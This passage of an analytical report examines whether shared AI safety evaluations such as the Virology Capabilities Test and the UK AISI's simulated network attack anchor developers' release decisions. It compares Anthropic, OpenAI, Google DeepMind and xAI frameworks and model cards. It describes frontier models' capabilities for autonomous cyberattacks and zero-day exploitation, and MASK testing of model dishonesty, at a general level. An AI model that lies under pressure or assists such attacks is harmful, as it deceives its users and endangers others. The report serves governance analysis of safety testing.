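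His mathematics carries over to AI developers, but his point about resources may not. A developer usually knows its own model better than a government institute does and can spend more on testing it. The shared result may also concern a different model. An eightfold difference in variance is less than a threefold difference in standard deviation. If Northgate's own estimate has a standard deviation of 10, the shared result needs a standard deviation of just over 28 to meet the condition. A shared test with a standard deviation of 20 meets it if the unknown difference between the tested model and Kestrel has its own standard deviation of slightly more than 20.

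In their *Social Value of Public Information* reply, Morris, Shin and Tong accept Svensson's conclusions, then ask whether an institution should publish anything at all. Publishing is better than silence only if α exceeds β(2*r* − 1). With β = 4 and *r* = 0.75, that threshold is 2, so publishing a shared test with α = 1 is worse than publishing nothing, even though making that test slightly better would help. On Northgate's scale, the companies' reported numbers would typically miss the truth by 10 points without a shared result and by about 11 with it. They would miss by about 9 if they ignored one another and correctly averaged the shared result with their own evidence.

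The reply also covers public and private signals that share an error. In one example, a central bank chooses between two announcements, one with half the variance of the other. The more precise announcement repeats an error already in the private signals, so the actors' average squared error is about 0.39, against 0.35 with the noisier but independent one. Svensson answers in a footnote that the more precise announcement still helps if the bank's information is good enough, for instance from averaging many private signals. The example gives an institute that tests AI models a reason to write new tasks instead of borrowing those that developers already use, even if the new ones are less precise.

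In *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, James and Lawler (2007) model a central bank that controls policy directly as well as making public announcements. They report that adding this direct control considerably strengthens Morris and Shin's original conclusions. A government that can restrict AI models as well as publish test results is in a somewhat similar position.

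Strategic conformity may also weaken the developer's own testing. Morris and Shin note that actors who expect to give private information little weight have less reason to gather it. If Northgate's managers know they will end up near the official number anyway, they will find it harder to justify another month of elicitation.

### Following what others did

A developer may follow its rivals because their decisions contain information, even if it has no wish to resemble them. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, show how this can lead a whole group to the wrong choice. In an informational cascade, people who have seen what others did find it best to do the same, regardless of their own information.

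Suppose several companies decide in turn whether to release similar models without extra safeguards. Each has run a private test that points to the right decision 70% of the time, and each can see the earlier companies' decisions but not their test results. The first company's test supports release, so it releases. If the second company's test also supports release, it releases too. If the second company's test points against release, the evidence is evenly balanced and it tosses a coin.

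If the first two companies have both released, the third should release even when its own test indicates danger. The first company's test certainly favoured release and the second's probably did, which together outweigh one contrary test. But because the third company would have released either way, later companies can learn nothing about its test from its decision. Every later company is therefore in the same position as the third.

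If each company's test is right 70% of the time, the cascade that eventually forms is right about 75% of the time, however many companies join. That is hardly better than one company deciding alone. If nine companies pooled their test results and followed the majority, they would be right about 90% of the time.

Shared evaluations can therefore protect against cascades. When later actors can see earlier signals as well as earlier decisions, contrary evidence accumulates and eventually changes what they do. An institute that publishes Kestrel's scores, the testing method and the failed attempts gives the next developer much more evidence to weigh than one that publishes only the word "pass". But any prominent publication also gives developers a number to coordinate around, so the same report could make cascades less likely while strengthening the pull that Morris and Shin describe.

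*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews evidence from thirty years of research. In one case, patients waiting for a transplant turned down good kidneys because earlier patients had refused them. In another, finance professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's mistakes instead of their own signals. According to the survey, a small amount of new public evidence can reverse such a cascade, because it rests on the information of the first few actors.

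In the simple version of the theory, the same decision is right for everyone. That fits AI developers poorly, since Northgate has different customers and safeguards from its rivals. Its rivals' two releases are therefore weaker evidence about Kestrel than they would be about an identical product, and Northgate's own warning may still outweigh them.

### Cover in court and before the board

The people who make a release decision also have careers to protect. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch mention two models of how such concerns affect managers' decisions. In one, by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, a manager imitates an earlier manager to look more able. In the other, by Jeffrey Zwiebel, managers stick to inferior industry standards because their employers judge them against their peers.

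A head of safety could be wrong whether she follows a shared result or her own evidence, but she is less likely to lose her job if everyone else was wrong too. Suppose Northgate's head of safety has evidence that Kestrel needs stronger safeguards, while the shared result suggests it doesn't. If she orders the safeguards and no attack follows, the board sees lost sales and can't tell whether she prevented anything. If she follows the shared result and a gang then uses Kestrel against a hospital, she can say that a recognised test rated the model low-risk.

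The law can add to this incentive. In American negligence cases, following industry custom is evidence of reasonable care but doesn't prove it. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tugs at the time had no radios. The court decided that the whole trade had been too slow to adopt them. Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, gives some protection to directors who rely in good faith on reports from carefully chosen experts. A certificate from a recognised testing body would be a convenient report of this kind.

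The protection is weaker if the developer's own evidence contradicts the shared result. Lawyers for the hospital could demand Northgate's internal estimates and ask why the company ignored them. A company that foresees this might strengthen its safeguards. It might also stop writing such estimates down, and outsiders would then lose the record they need to detect anchoring. Courts have rarely had to apply these rules to dangerous-capability evaluations, so it is uncertain how much protection a shared test would provide.

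### Does a common floor become a ceiling?

Developers are free to exceed a shared minimum requirement, but critics worry that few will. If meeting the minimum already satisfies customers, lawyers and the board, extra safeguards add costs and bring little reward, so companies that would have done more may do only the minimum.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, worry more about what happens without a minimum threshold. Outsiders often can't check developers' thresholds, so a company with weak ones can claim to honour much the same commitments as its competitors. Those competitors then face pressure to match it instead of keeping stricter safeguards. Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold and a shared way of measuring it, and they explicitly let companies set stricter thresholds.

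Both sides could be right about the pressure and still disagree about the floor, because they compare it with different alternatives. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three developers would choose protection levels of 30, 50 and 70 if they ignored one another, and a standards body sets a floor of 40. If all three then provide only the required 40, average protection falls from 50 to 40, but the weakest developer improves from 30 to 40. An attacker who can choose freely among similar models will use the least protected one, so the floor may still have reduced the danger. If competition would otherwise have lowered all three to 30, the floor also raises the average.

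The floor does harm if the careful developers would have kept their stronger protections without it and those protections mattered, perhaps because the most careful developer also had the most capable model. Anterola and colleagues argue that a race to the bottom is a risk but do not measure one. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disputes the risk. According to *AI Round-Up* (2026), a monthly review by the law firm Fladgate, he thinks laboratories already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace.

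In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, although no shared minimum standard required it to. Fladgate reports that in the same month Anthropic said it would not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the British government's institute for testing before release, a first for a major model. Developers can evidently hold themselves to their own standards, and they can also opt out of shared ones when nobody can compel them to take part.

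The unit a floor is written in also affects whether developers stop there. A company can reach a required test score and consider the job done. Anterola and colleagues instead express the limit for deliberate misuse as expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply attempts per year by the probability of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. They multiply the total by a factor for the release conditions, which is 1 for a service open to the public, lower for restricted access and possibly higher than 1 for downloadable weights.

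Suppose the limit is 100 units of extra harm a year. A model that would add 80 units when offered to the public as a service meets the limit. If publishing the weights multiplies that harm by 1.5, the same model would add 120 units and exceed it. The developer would then have to add safeguards or restrict access, so two companies with the same test score could face different requirements under the same limit.

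This design needs numbers that nobody has yet. Anterola and colleagues describe their own values for cyberattacks as illustrative, and find the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any numerical floor. No body has the power to audit companies against such a floor and penalise them. In the frameworks Anterola and colleagues compared, OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks described roughly the same harm as Google DeepMind's only cyberattack threshold, but no other company had an equivalent of OpenAI's most dangerous level, "Critical". A floor based on what these companies already had in common would leave that level to each developer's discretion.

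### Who should write the standard?

Companies would have even more reason to follow a shared standard if their largest competitors wrote it and customers or regulators insisted on it. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few dominant companies defining them. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published on 13 September 2026, he calls this a cartel and compares it to credit ratings.

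In Gomez's account, the American securities regulator gave three rating firms official status in 1975 and never published criteria for others to earn it. Companies paid the firms to rate their bonds. The firms later gave their highest rating to securities built on risky mortgages, with disastrous results for the world economy. The comparison suggests how an official rating can replace the judgement of people who should check for themselves. But it is only an analogy, and Cohere competes with the companies Gomez criticises. At an investment summit in Toronto two days later, he said that solutions would come from the public and governments, in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*).

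Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, a US antitrust enforcer, raised a similar objection, which he described as his personal opinion. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for new regulation and an exemption from antitrust law at the same time. He argued that the rules could keep out new competitors while the exemption would let the established companies coordinate. The Trump administration has since dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

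The laboratories disagree about what antitrust relief they need. Law360 describes a request for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, but Amodei asked in September for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said his company had already worked with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to do so. Antitrust experts cited by The Indian Express also thought existing law allowed companies to coordinate against catastrophic risks.

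Altman defended coordination as a way to make sure the industry has "enough time to do this safely", according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Hassabis argued that most of the money for a testing organisation would probably have to come from industry, because large-scale tests need expensive computing power and world-class staff. Industry funding is practical, but it would recreate the funding arrangement that Gomez blames in the rating agencies. Senator Bernie Sanders rejected voluntary industry standards and called for binding international rules.

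Critics of the large laboratories warn that a standard could be so demanding that only rich companies can afford to meet it, or so lenient that it only certifies what its founders already do. A demanding standard might require a small developer to buy tests and safeguards that are unnecessary according to its own evidence. Under a lenient standard, developers would treat the minimum requirements as all they need to do. Opening the drafting to smaller companies and outside experts could reduce both risks, though smaller companies have commercial interests too.

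The effect on competition also depends on what the companies agree on. A shared way of measuring dangerous capabilities still lets each company decide what to do with its result. An agreement about when to release models, or how fast to improve them, limits competition directly. Thresholds fall in between because, as *The “Safety” Cartel* in the newsletter AI Central points out, a company that helps set a threshold also influences when a competitor's model can reach the market.

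The law on such cooperation is unsettled. AI Central reports that American authorities withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. When the newsletter appeared, they had finished collecting comments on a replacement but had not issued one. Companies that are unsure what they may tell one another will probably share fewer of their test results, while their release decisions will remain public. Cascades begin under these conditions, when a developer can see its rivals' decisions but not their evidence.

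## What do safety frameworks and model reports show about developers' use of shared tests?

Developers publish some of their evidence in safety frameworks and model reports. A safety framework sets out in advance how test results should count. A model report, also called a model card or system card, lists the tests a company ran on a model and the scores. Together, these documents show how much weight a developer claims to give a shared test.

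### Four degrees of reliance

Suppose Northgate runs Kestrel through a public set of hacking tasks. Its framework could give the score any of four roles:

- *Mentioned.* Northgate names the test or prints the score, but attaches no consequence to it.
- *One input among several.* Staff weigh the score along with their own trials, expert opinion and what they know about the safeguards. No particular number obliges them to do anything.
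- *Numerical trigger.* A stated score has a stated consequence. At 50%, for example, Northgate has to run a longer study or add safeguards, but its managers still decide about the release.
- *Decisive.* Above 50% Northgate does not release Kestrel, whatever else it knows.

A test can settle a company's safety judgement when the model scores low but be only one input when it scores high. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, cite Frontier Model Forum guidance for the idea that a score below human experts can "rule out" a risk. A company that follows this idea may stop investigating after a low score and start a longer inquiry after a high one. If a low score made such a company too confident that its model was safe, the error would be hard to notice because nobody would be collecting the evidence that might contradict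 the score.

The scope for anchoring also depends on how far a score determines the decision. If the score alone decides, staff make no estimate that it could bias, but any error in the test directly affects the decision. If the score is one input among several, staff can give it far too much weight without outsiders being able to tell.

### Where the frameworks stand

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats tests as one input to safety judgements. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, the company writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail on what evaluations will determine" whether a model has passed a threshold. It asks developers to make a "strong argument" that their models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's own risk assessment is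 adequate. Anthropic concedes that this flexibility means developers may disagree widely about what a good assessment looks like. It would prefer outside bodies to judge the arguments of all frontier developers.

OpenAI comes closer to a numerical trigger. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 describes levels of dangerous capability in words, but according to Reed and colleagues, the company also sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are results suggesting that a model may have reached one of those levels. Reed and colleagues would like OpenAI to share these thresholds more publicly. Reaching a threshold doesn't establish that the model has reached the level. Anterola and colleagues also recount that OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having reached its "High" level for biological and chemical risk while stating that it lacked "definitive evidence" for this. A separate document, OpenAI's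 *Frontier Governance Framework*, has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

Under Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025, the company judges whether a model helps with cyberattacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". No test score measures this directly, so a shared test can only be one input. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets out general processes and lets the company adopt the best available evaluations as testing methods improve. Microsoft can therefore use shared tests without tying a decision to any particular one, which also fits the second degree.

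Meta and Amazon are on METR's list of twelve companies with published frameworks. In versions from early 2025, Meta asked whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, and Amazon asked whether it would materially help a non-expert make a weapon. A public test can provide evidence on either question, but a score alone is not enough to answer it. Anterola and colleagues cite a METR count that found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks. The others have no threshold that a score could inform.

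### Does xAI still tie decisions to public benchmarks?

xAI, the maker of the Grok models, once went further than these companies. In a draft of February 2025, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), it set out a table of public tests with a column for thresholds. For the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory work with viruses, the entry read "X% (e.g. 15%)". Next to it stood two reference scores, 22.1% for expert virologists and 35.4% for the best language models of January 2025. The 15% was a placeholder, and xAI left the real thresholds to a later version. It is tempting to see the reference scores as anchors for whoever had to fill in the X, but nothing shows how xAI arrived at its example.

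By the end of the year, xAI had published two numerical conditions for releasing a model. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on a test that xAI had developed internally with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The second condition was "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a public test that compares the answers a model gives when asked neutrally with those it gives under pressure to lie.

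These numerical triggers were close to decisive for a model that failed them. But the 1 in 20 threshold concerned how well the safeguards worked, and MASK measures honesty, so neither measured what xAI's model could help an attacker do. xAI also listed four public tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, including the virology test and Cybench's hacking tasks, but gave no threshold for any of them. It planned to add more thresholds later.

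On cyberattacks, the same framework contains perhaps the clearest case of a company basing its safeguards on someone else's test. xAI reported that independent assessments had found its models less able than a human professional to chain many exploits together, and gave this as its reason for relying on its basic policy of refusing harmful requests. It did not name the assessors, so other developers could not tell whether the same test would suit them.

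xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, contains none of this. xAI now says it "may utilize public and internal benchmarks", but names none and gives no numerical threshold. The final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". xAI refers to risk tiers without describing them. It also dropped the Frontier Model Forum from its list of outside standards, keeping only two general ones for managing AI risk. On the published wording, benchmarks do not anchor xAI's safety judgements, because they have gone from providing a numerical trigger to being one input among several.

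Six weeks later, xAI wrote as if the triggers still existed. Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) describes the biology and chemistry tests as "safety-threshold evaluations" under the June framework and states that the model scored below the framework's thresholds for dangerous knowledge. Grok 4.6 got 67.4% on the virology test and 90.0% on the biology part of WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The framework gives no numbers for these thresholds. xAI may have unpublished numerical thresholds, but outsiders can't check whether the scores are below them.

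xAI also now uses a corrected version of the honesty test MASK, which no longer counts obvious role-play as lying. It reports a dishonesty rate of 1.9% on this version, which can't be compared with the old limit of 50% because that limit applied to the original grading.

Replacing fixed numbers with judgement doesn't necessarily make safety decisions worse. A limit that lets a model lie in almost half of the test cases is a poor guide to safety, and a company that follows it may make worse decisions than one that relies on its own judgement. But with a fixed limit, outsiders could at least see when the company had broken its own rule, which is probably why the Future of Life Institute counted missing quantitative thresholds as a weakness.

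### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

SecureBio and its partners built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) from 322 questions contributed by dozens of expert virologists. The questions cover practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment failed. They are meant to test tacit knowledge, which scientists pick up at the bench and seldom write down. Many people have assumed that a lack of this knowledge stops an amateur with a textbook from making a biological weapon.

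The expert score of 22.1% comes from virologists who answered questions in their own fields. It is low partly because the scoring is strict. In the standard format, each question comes with several statements, and the test-taker must identify every correct one to get any credit. If each question had five statements and someone judged each of them correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of a fully correct answer would be *q*⁵. A score of 22% would then correspond to judging about 74% of the statements correctly.

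The test also has an easier format, in which the test-taker picks a single right answer. OpenAI used it in the model report for o3, released in April 2025, and found that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio later tested the two models in the standard format, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier version may have reached a ceiling, so that a better model could no longer score higher. Both organisations used a version of the same test, but anyone who relied on OpenAI's figures would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

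Scores have risen since, and in July 2026 Anterola and colleagues put the best models at around 52%, more than twice the expert score. OpenAI also reports a test called "Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology" in the system card for *GPT-5.5 Instant*.

A model that beats virologists on VCT could still be of little use to a terrorist. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage:

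*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅ × *p*₆.

VCT mostly concerns the third stage, in which the attacker modifies the virus. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker gets through the other five stages 1% of the time. If a model raises success at the third stage from 20% to 60%, the chance of a completed attack triples from 0.2% to 0.6%, but the physical work in the other stages still stops most attempts. Anterola and colleagues warn against taking too much comfort from this, because attackers can often choose between several ways of getting materials or spreading an agent. Assuming only one way through each of those stages therefore understates the risk. Laboratory automation may also be lowering the physical barriers.

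Anthropic's own trials measure the risk more directly, by comparing how well people plan an attack with and without a model's help. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and with Claude Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97. Anthropic had set a threshold of 2 in advance. Anterola and colleagues consider these trials the most relevant evidence on biological risk, but the samples were small, Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, and outsiders can't repeat the trials. Between the same two models, the VCT score rose only from about 35% to 38%. Anthropic based its numerical threshold on its private test and used the shared test as supporting evidence. If this is common, counting how often developers cite VCT will overstate how much they depend on it.

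### Three reports on one test

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (August 2025) proposed a common checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. Under the checklist, a developer should explain what threat a test is relevant to, how it built and graded the test, how it elicited the model's abilities, how the model and humans performed, and how it interpreted the result. If some details are too dangerous to publish, the developer can show them to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead.

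STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. A company could meet every item on the checklist with a badly designed test if it described the test fully, though that description would give readers a chance to spot the flaws.

In October 2025 three members of the group, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, used the checklist to compare the model reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Usually two of them graded each test separately, then all three settled any disagreements. They sent the results to the companies for comment. All three model reports included some version of VCT.

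| | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format of VCT | One right answer | All correct statements | One right answer |
| Confidence interval for the score | No | No | Yes |
| Human expert score | Yes | Yes | No |
| Result that would falsify the conclusion | No | No | No |

A confidence interval gives a score's margin of error, which is about five percentage points either way for a score near 50% on 322 questions. A company whose model's score rises from 48% to 51% therefore can't be sure that the model has improved, and readers who aren't given the interval may not realise this.

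Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Without a human score, readers can tell which model did better but not whether either is capable enough to worry about. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to the six results, they found that Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. However, the virologists took VCT in a harder format than Gemini did, so the chart may overstate Gemini's performance relative to theirs.

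The missing falsification conditions matter most when judging whether shared tests influence developers' decisions. Suppose Northgate reports that Kestrel scored 45% on VCT and concludes that the risk is acceptable. If it never stated which score would have changed that conclusion, it might have concluded the same at 25% or 65%, and nobody can tell whether the test affected the decision. If Northgate had written beforehand that it would strengthen safeguards after a score above 50% together with a strong result in its own trial, an outsider could see what role the shared test had.

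The companies differed in how much they disclosed about this. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how they would combine into a higher or lower risk level. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole rather than commit to a formula. They ask only that developers publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a much higher risk than expected, which developers could revise later.

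At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria in the researchers' summary at least in part, and no report met the other seven. All three reports lacked falsification conditions, example questions and full details of elicitation. Google DeepMind's report did worst. None of its tests met more than 5 of the 19 criteria that applied, while Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23. The researchers chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so the typical report of early 2025 was probably worse. The researchers had also helped write the standard they used for grading, and the companies had published their reports before it existed.

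xAI's card for Grok 4.6 shows that some of the same gaps remained in August 2026. xAI does state that it tested the final version of the model, and that it switched off the usual safeguards for the virology test. It gives no confidence interval and no human score, and it does not specify which VCT format it used. The difference is large enough to matter. In the harder format 67.4% would be three times the expert average, while in the easier one it would be only a little above what o1 scored in 2025. Grok 4.6 also did 1.9 points better than Grok 4.5, which is small enough to be chance.

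### Different thresholds for the same test

Two companies could get the same score on the same test and still have different duties under their frameworks. Developers' thresholds are most alike for known biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's threshold concerns help for people with "basic technical backgrounds", OpenAI's concerns help for "novice" actors, and Google DeepMind's concerns attackers with low to medium resources. Anterola and colleagues find these descriptions similar enough that a common threshold looks feasible, though they would rather base it on measurements than on similar wording.

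Companies that agree on a threshold's wording can still interpret the same test result differently. VCT compares a model with experts, while these thresholds are about what a novice could do with the model's help. From the same 45% score, one company might reason that a model with expert knowledge can coach a beginner, and another that the beginner would still fail in the lab. In its April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes the company's lower threshold.

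The descriptions diverge further for novel weapons. In the same report, Anthropic conceded that on a literal reading many existing models already gave "significant help" to people working on such weapons. It called this a poor match for the risk it had in mind and expected to revise the wording. By July, Anthropic's threshold required that a model "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" behind such a weapon, so that a well-funded team would not need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model with the same test scores could therefore meet the old description but not the new one. OpenAI's highest biological level covers a model that helps experts or completes the engineering by itself, and Google DeepMind publishes no equivalent.

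The companies also use different baselines to measure how much a model helps. OpenAI's High level for biology compares the model with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind's cyber threshold uses a world without generative AI. The same model will usually look more dangerous against an older baseline.

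Disagreement is widest over cyberattacks. Researchers have tested frontier models on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack. Anterola and colleagues consider this test the best public indicator of the skills these thresholds describe, but not a direct estimate of success against real targets. Suppose three developers each have a model that completes all 32 steps.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the result would be strong evidence for the High capability level. A model reaches that level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

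Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the harm that would follow. Its staff would have to judge who would use the model, against which targets, and how much damage they would add. If the model mainly succeeded against software that few important services use, the extra harm might not be severe, so the same capability can meet OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Google DeepMind's approach is closer to what people ultimately care about, but OpenAI's is easier to test.

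The result would trigger nothing under Anthropic's policy, because the policy has no cyber threshold. In an earlier version, Anthropic named cyberattacks as a possible danger but wrote that the right threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present". It dropped the category in the February 2026 version, and the table of thresholds in the July version still has no row for it. Anthropic still tests for cyber capabilities and can choose to restrict a model, but the policy does not require it to do so at any particular score.

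On automated AI research, by contrast, the three companies come closest to a common threshold but have the least in common to test with. Anterola and colleagues found that a threshold based on the pace of AI progress would cover the language of all three. In Anthropic's version, one trigger is progress at twice the usual rate, with AI doing enough of the research to be a plausible cause. No public test measures this rate, and each developer would have to measure it largely from its own records.

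### Stated reliance and actual influence

Frameworks and reports are good evidence of what a developer has promised, because changes to them are easy to date and hard to dispute. They show that xAI had a limit tied to a public test in December 2025 but no longer had one in June 2026, and that Anthropic has not bound itself to any cyber score. They show much less about how a team uses a test result to make a decision.

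A shared test can matter more than a company's documents suggest. Northgate's framework might never mention VCT, but if its biologists saw a low VCT score before running their own trial, the score could still influence how they ran it. The published report would list both results without showing which one people saw first. Anthropic openly hopes for a related kind of influence. It wants outside reviewers' judgements of its risk reports to "carry significant weight" with the public and its own employees, though the policy can't show how much weight they actually carry.

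Shared tests can also influence developers less than it seems. A company might choose a numerical trigger that it already knows its next model will not reach, or decide after seeing all the scores which test to present as the important one. When three developers report the same test, they may all find it useful, or each may include it because readers would ask why it was missing. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both used an early variant of VCT with a slightly different set of questions from the final version. This suggests they got the test from the same supplier at about the same time, but not that they gave it the same weight.

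Corrections to a shared test offer a better opportunity to see whether it influences developers, because the evidence changes while the model stays the same. When SecureBio retested o3, an apparent tie with o1 became a nine-point lead for o3. If OpenAI had then announced a higher risk estimate for o3 and cited the new score, outsiders would have had good reason to think that the shared test influenced the estimate. An unchanged estimate would be harder to interpret, because OpenAI might have been too attached to its first estimate or might already have known from its own tests that o3 was better than o1 at virology.

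## Have developers with similar results made the same deployment decisions?

In the spring of 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, tested two new models on the same simulated attack on a company network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each completed the attack at least once, which no earlier model had done. Anthropic announced on 7 April that about fifty organisations would get Mythos Preview, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April.

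The two companies did not have the same scores when they made their decisions, and their own tests had found different things. Their decisions therefore don't show that the shared test had no influence on either company.

### Three scores for one model

In AISI's simulation, "The Last Ones", the model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that this would take a human 20 hours. By late March, AISI had published results for seven earlier models, so both developers could have known about the test and what counted as a high score.

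AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published after Anthropic's announcement, reports that Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 runs on a simulated network. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. AISI did not extend that conclusion to well-defended systems, because the simulated network had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

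GPT-5.5 has three scores on the same test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), dated the day of the release, gives AISI's pre-release result as 1 of 10. A week later AISI published a result of 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. The two models' matching scores of 3 of 10 therefore come from different months, April for Mythos Preview and May for GPT-5.5.

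With so few runs, chance could explain most of these differences. If both models had the same true success rate and finished 4 of 20 runs between them, those successes would split at least as unevenly as 3 to 1 about 58% of the time. If they finished 9 runs between them, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3 would occur about 37% of the time. GPT-5.5 was the strongest model overall on AISI's shorter expert-level tasks, but its lead was within the margin of error. According to the system card, AISI concluded that GPT-5.5's result might indicate an ability to attack small company networks with weak security, which is close to its verdict on Mythos Preview.

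### What the companies knew when they decided

OpenAI published AISI's result of 1 of 10 on release day, so it had the figure beforehand. It also knew that the highest score on the test was 3 of 10. The OpenAI safety group that judged the cyber safeguards sufficient drew on an internal version of the system card, so it probably saw the AISI result. The results of 2 of 10 and 3 of 10 came too late to influence release decisions, unless someone shared them privately beforehand.

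Anthropic's case is less certain. AISI published its score after the announcement but later called this testing "pre-deployment". Anthropic writes in its system card for Mythos Preview that outside groups, including government organisations, tested the model for cyber and other risks, and that it used their results in its overall risk assessment. Anthropic therefore probably had the 3 of 10 score, or at least an early version of it, before 7 April. Neither organisation says when Anthropic received it.

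| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Limited release, 7 April 2026 | Public release, 23 April 2026 |
| AISI score before the decision | Probably 3 of 10, shared privately | 1 of 10 |
| AISI scores after it | 6 of 10 for a newer checkpoint | 2 of 10, then 3 of 10 |
| Developer's own main finding | Working attacks on unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers | No complete working attack on hardened software |
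| Who got access | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | The public, with more cyber help for verified defenders |

### Different evidence behind similar scores

Anthropic says it based its decision on its own tests, in which Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic worried that attackers would use the same skill if everyone had access, so it limited access to a small number of partners who would use the model for defence. According to a footnote in the system card, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no cyber threshold, did not require this restriction.

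OpenAI tested for nearly the same skill and got a different result. It had GPT-5.5 use large amounts of computing power to search for flaws in widely used, hardened software, including browsers. The model searched for days and found promising flaws, some of which gave it partial control of a program, but it never turned one into a complete working attack. OpenAI took this as important evidence that GPT-5.5 belonged at the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework but below "Critical". A model can reach Critical by building working zero-day attacks on many hardened real-world systems without human intervention.

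OpenAI also ran its own set of 15 simulated networks, and GPT-5.5 broke into 14 of them, compared with 11 for GPT-5.4. Despite this strong result, OpenAI gave more weight to the model's weaker record at finding new flaws. AISI's test seems to have had little effect on the classification either, since OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 High even though neither had finished AISI's network.

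The two models scored almost the same on the shared test but differed on the developers' private tests. Both developers seem to have given most weight to their own evidence, though this is an inference from what they chose to publish. Neither has disclosed what it would have done if AISI's score had been 0 or 8 out of 10, and each designed and interpreted its own tests. Commercial reasons may also have mattered. Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens (the word fragments a model processes) of input and $125 per million of output, a price that would have put off many ordinary customers anyway.

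### Who could use the models, and how?

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic allowed them to use the model only for defensive security. 9to5Mac (2026) reported that by June Anthropic was extending the programme to around 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, and that each new one first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

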